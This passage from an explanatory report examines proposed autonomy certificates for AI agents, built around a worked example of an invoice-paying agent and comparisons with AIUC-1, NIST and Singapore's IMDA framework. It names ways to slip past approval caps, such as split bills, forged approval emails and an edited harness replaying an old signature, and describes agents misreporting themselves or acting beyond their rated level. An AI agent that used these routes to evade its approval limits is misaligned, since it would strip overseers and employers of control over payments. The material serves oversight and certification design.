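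Under the last principle, the retailer would have a weak case if Amazon had warned it that Kiro inherits its operator's permissions and had offered a simple way to restrict them. Without a warning, Amazon would be the better party to charge, because it could protect every customer with one change. A warning also matters to who controls the autonomy level, because an administrator who gives an engineer wide access chooses that access for Kiro only if they know Kiro will inherit it.

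California's AB 316 would prevent Amazon from defending itself in court by saying that Kiro had acted autonomously. Amazon could still argue that a user had set the permissions wrongly, as it said in February 2026, because the law lets a defendant point to someone else's fault.

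## Certificates that cap an agent's autonomy

Courts decide who pays for a loss only after an agent has caused it. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test the agent beforehand and issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which the agent may operate. The software firm could then show employers a certificate that caps its invoice agent at level 4.

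### How a developer would get a certificate

Each certificate would cover one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) in one operating environment. The procedure goes like this:

1. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
2. The developer also submits an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent will behave at a given level and no higher.
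3. The certifier runs its own private tests to check the agent against the case.
4. If the agent passes, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If it fails, the developer can return with a changed agent or a better case.
5. If the specification or environment changes, the developer has to renew the certificate by repeating the procedure, though the certifier may handle minor changes faster.

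The autonomy case is structured like the safety case, which engineers use to argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. For the invoice agent, the objective might be that no payment above 500 euros goes out without the clerk's approval. The firm would argue that its harness holds every such payment and submit code and test logs as evidence. The case would apply only to the bank connection and payment tools the firm described.

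Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AISI, a company, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. This would help people who combine agents into teams. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

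The proposal also has a gap when agents are combined. If the employer's purchasing agent, acting as the user, approves the large invoices, a level 4 certificate would still be accurate even though no person had seen a payment. A certificate meant to keep people involved would have to specify a human approver.

Even then, the certificate would cap the agent's autonomy only if someone could measure the level, the specification stayed stable, the certificate bound whoever reconfigured the agent, and other parties checked it.

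### Assisted evaluation

To measure the level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent works through a set of test tasks with a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, who gives more help in each round and records it. The tester picks a success threshold, T, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent without any help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is at level 5.
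2. If it falls short, run it again and let the user give the kind of help a level 4 user gives, such as approving or rejecting actions.
3. Keep adding help, one level at a time, until the agent reaches T.
4. Assign a level based on the help the user gave in the successful round.

The assigned level is roughly the highest one at which the agent, given the help typical of that level, scores at least the threshold T. Identifying a level 1 agent takes five rounds, which is expensive. The tester can save money by starting at the level they expect and then adding or removing help.

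Suppose a certifier tests three versions of the invoice agent on 200 bills, 60 of them above 500 euros, and sets T at 95%. The scores below are invented.

| Version | No help | With approvals (level 4) | With advice as well (level 3) | Assigned level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model, 500-euro approval rule | 69% | 98% | – | 4 |
| Strong model, no approval rule | 97% | – | – | 5 |
| Weak model, no approval rule | 80% | 80% | 96% | 3 |

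Without help, the first version pays 138 of the 140 small bills correctly but leaves the 60 large ones unpaid because no one approves them. It passes at level 4 once the tester starts approving bills. The second version passes without help. Both results match how the firm designed the agent.

The third version never asks for approval, so the tester's willingness to approve makes no difference. It reaches T only after the tester tells it which suppliers and bank accounts are genuine, so it is rated level 3. In a real accounts department, nobody would know to tell it this. The agent would pay all 200 bills by itself, 40 of them wrongly, so it would be working at level 5.

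### Help needed and help required by design

The third version shows that the evaluation doesn't quite measure autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it. Their definition depends on the agent's design, but the evaluation measures the "minimum level of user involvement needed" for success. The two differ when an agent needs help and doesn't ask for it. This is a serious flaw in a test meant to cap autonomy, because an incompetent agent that acts alone could get a misleadingly low level.

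The flaw could probably be fixed by having the standby user respond only to the agent's requests. The third version would then fail every round, and the certifier could refuse to certify it. This change would fit Feng and colleagues' other description of the goal, which is to measure the involvement an agent requests and is closer to their definition. The procedure is an early sketch, so it shouldn't be expected to handle every case.

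The choice of T also affects the level. At 65%, the first version would count as level 5 even though it left every large bill unpaid. At 98%, the second would lose its level 5 rating without any change to the agent. The certifier should set T, since a developer could choose a value that gives its agent the level it wants.

The certifier also needs to test a cap by trying to push the agent above its level. It could submit a bill for 501 euros, split a large bill into small ones, or send an email claiming that the clerk had already approved the payment. If none of 300 such attempts succeeds, a standard statistical rule implies that the cap's true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an employer that pays 1,000 large bills a month might pay up to ten of them without approval. The certifier can reduce this uncertainty by inspecting the harness's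 code if the harness enforces the limit, but it has little to rely on except the tests if the limit depends on the model's habit of asking for approval.

Certifiers would also have to agree on a scale, because a certificate that just said "level 3" would confuse buyers. Lassiter and Bent describe three ways of grading autonomy, based on the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role or the user's role. On one of these scales, the AI acts as a consultant to the person at level 2, whereas level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale has the person as the consultant to the AI.

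### How long a specification lasts

Software firms change their agents often. An existing certification for AI agents, AIUC-1, typically takes four to eight weeks, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. If an autonomy certificate took that long and the software firm changed a prompt or tool every month, the invoice agent would almost never have a valid certificate.

Faster renewal for minor changes would help, but someone has to decide which changes are minor. When the firm replaced the invoice agent's model and kept every setting the same, the change looked minor, but the agent stopped telling the clerk about changed bank details.

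The certifier could instead certify only the part of the harness that enforces the limit. If every payment has to pass through one piece of code that holds any above 500 euros, the firm can change the model without weakening that rule, as long as it doesn't add another route to the bank. This certificate would stay valid much longer but cover less. For example, it couldn't guarantee that the agent would ask about a suspicious bill for 300 euros.

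### Agents whose level is a user setting

A Claude Code user can change a setting to go from approving most actions to approving almost none. If a certificate must state the highest level at which an agent can operate, the certifier would seem to have to certify Claude Code at its most permissive setting. Most coding agents would then get certificates at or near the top of the scale. An employer that locked its agents to a cautious mode would hold the same certificate as one that let its programmers choose any mode, and developers would get no credit for building cautious modes.

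Certifying the default setting would be worse, because the stated maximum would be false as soon as a user chose a more permissive mode. The certifier could also treat the setting as part of the specification, so that any change voids the certificate. This would keep the certificate accurate but would be impractical, since a clerk who raised the threshold from 500 to 600 euros would need a new one.

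A better answer is to certify the highest setting that particular people can reach. For the invoice agent, this could mean two certificates:

| What the certificate covers | Highest threshold for approval | Who could still exceed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product as the firm ships it | 10,000 euros | The firm, in its next release; anyone who edits the software |
| One employer's installation | 2,000 euros for clerks | The employer's administrator, up to 10,000 euros |

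An agent should be certified at the highest autonomy setting available to the people the certificate covers. If users can turn off every approval and nobody can prevent it, the agent belongs at level 5.

Both certificates would put the invoice agent at level 4, so they should also state the amounts.

Some agents would need several levels. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes one that handles internal IT requests at Dayos, a business-software company. The agent resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sorted the requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review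 was realistic. A buyer would learn far more from a certificate that lists a level for each type of request than from one that gives a single level for the whole agent.

### What could make a certificate binding

A certificate can't stop an administrator from raising the clerk's threshold, so something else has to enforce the stated maximum. The firm that applied for the certificate may not know when an administrator has raised the threshold.

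The simplest way to cap an agent's autonomy is to lock its settings. Coding agents already let administrators forbid certain modes, and a certifier could test whether those locks work. But the employer controls the locks, so they restrict only its employees.

The certifier could also digitally sign the approved configuration. Before accepting a payment, the employer's bank would check that the agent's current configuration matched the signed one. If an administrator had raised the threshold, the two wouldn't match and the bank would refuse the payment. This works only if the agent reports its configuration accurately. OpenCode passed itself off as Claude Code to get subscription prices, and an edited harness could similarly send the bank an old signature.

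Secure hardware makes that kind of deception harder. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Every action passes through a protected part of the computer, which blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt. Capping the money the agent can move mainly limits its agency, but the same hardware could limit its autonomy by requiring a clerk's signature on each large payment.

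Outsiders could also refuse to deal with uncertified agents. Feng and colleagues compare autonomy certificates to the ones that secure websites. Web certificates work largely because browsers check them automatically and warn people about sites that fail. Nobody yet does this for agents, though banks, app stores and cloud providers could. Banks may have the best reason to, because they already spend money fighting payment fraud.

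After a loss, an insurer could examine the agent's logs and refuse to pay if the employer had exceeded the certified level. The insurer wouldn't need to check anything while the agent was running, and the employer would have a good reason to stay within the limit even if no software enforced it. Anyone who runs an agent without insurance wouldn't have this incentive.

A law could bind everyone within its reach. Autonomy certificates would need penalties like those behind the UK's authorisation of self-driving cars.

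### Certificates for open-weight models

A certifier couldn't assign an autonomy level to an open-weight model alone, because the level also depends on the harness. But it could certify an invoice agent that the software firm built on a downloaded model. In one respect that would be easier than certifying an agent built on Claude, because a downloaded model stays the same until the firm replaces it, whereas a lab can withdraw or replace a model it hosts.

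However, the certificate would bind only the firm. Anyone else could download the same model and run it without approvals or a certificate. Open-source harnesses have the same problem. A certificate for the official version of OpenClaw would give no information about a copy whose owner had edited the permission rules.

Refusing uncertified agents would help only where an agent needs something from a party that checks for certificates. An uncertified invoice agent can't pay anyone if the bank refuses it. But MJ Rathbun's operator needed only a GitHub account and a blog. GitHub could require certificates from agents, but the operator could have registered the account as a person's, so the requirement would depend on GitHub's ability to tell agents from people.

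IMDA advises organisations that deploy OpenClaw not to use it unmodified for financial transactions, to tighten its permissive settings, and to test the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions. It also recommends enforcing human approval in the system, not just in the prompt, where possible. This is sensible advice for an employer, but it doesn't stop someone who wants an unsupervised agent from running one.

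### AIUC-1

The closest thing on the market to an autonomy certificate is AIUC-1, which the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025. Companies that sell AI agents can have them certified against more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society.

The vendor and the assessors first define which agent, tools and data the assessors will examine. AIUC then attacks the agent with test prompts to see, for example, whether it leaks data or uses tools unsafely. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against AIUC-1, says auditors must also review the agent's code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* includes a similar audit of a company's policies and controls.

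AIUC-1 certifies that a vendor has tested for and managed risks such as unsafe tool use, but it doesn't assign the agent an autonomy level. Cursor, for example, is certified, although its users can change how often it asks for approval. An employer can take the certificate as evidence of testing, but can't infer from it how much the agent will do on its own.

AIUC retests agents every quarter between annual audits, according to Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Companies must also run internal tests before releasing changes that need formal review, as CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains. These rules are looser than the renewal rule Feng and colleagues propose and more practical for a firm that updates its product every month, but a change could go up to three months without an outside test.

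Zeltser's concerns about AIUC-1 certificates would also apply to autonomy certificates. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent and which tools the certificate covers. The vendor also picks its own auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop the standard, adds that AIUC's team works with companies to fix gaps before the tests.

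Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. This is partly persuasive, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears and how much it earns from certification. Autonomy certificates would be more credible if the certifier didn't rely on repeat business from the developers it tests.

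### NIST and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, set out plans to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It did not include a certificate or a scale of autonomy. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the standards could eventually influence what government buyers and financial supervisors require. The identity research may matter most for certificates, because a bank can't check an agent's certificate unless it can tell which agent it is dealing with.

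Singapore has gone further on autonomy itself. IMDA's framework for organisations that deploy agents describes four degrees of human involvement, based on Feng and colleagues' levels. In the third, the agent does the work and a person approves only critical steps, such as "making a payment above a predefined amount", which is how the invoice agent works. IMDA also suggests letting users set their own approval limits, and recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes will trigger a review. It advises them to track how often people reject an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, which a certificate based only on the agent's design would not cover.

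In October 2026 IMDA added a testing kit that checks, among other things, whether an agent respected its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The same day, it announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others. Singapore therefore has most of the parts of an autonomy certificate: a scale, a way to test agents and outside testers. But the accreditation applies to the testers, and no agent gets a certificate stating its autonomy level. In November the government was still developing safeguards and standards for agents (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

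| Scheme | Whom it certifies or guides | Does it grade autonomy? | What happens after a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy certificates (proposed) | Certifies a developer's agent | Yes, in five levels | The developer must renew, faster if the change is minor |
| AIUC-1 | Certifies a vendor's agent | No | The vendor tests significant changes; AIUC retests quarterly |
| NIST's initiative | Supports standards for industry | No | No rule yet |
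| Singapore's framework | Guides organisations that deploy agents | Yes, in four degrees, as guidance | The organisation reviews changes that meet its own triggers |

A risk framework from the University of California, Berkeley also grades autonomy, using six levels from 0 to 5, and calls for emergency shutdown and detailed logs at the top two, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*.

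If the software firm raised the invoice agent's default threshold from 500 to 5,000 euros, the consequences would depend on the scheme. With an AIUC-1 certificate, the firm would have to test the update if it counted as a change needing formal review. An employer following IMDA's advice would review the update if somebody noticed it and it met one of the triggers for review. An autonomy certificate for "level 4" alone might remain valid, because the agent would still ask for approval of some bills, but one for "level 4, with approval above 500 euros" would not.
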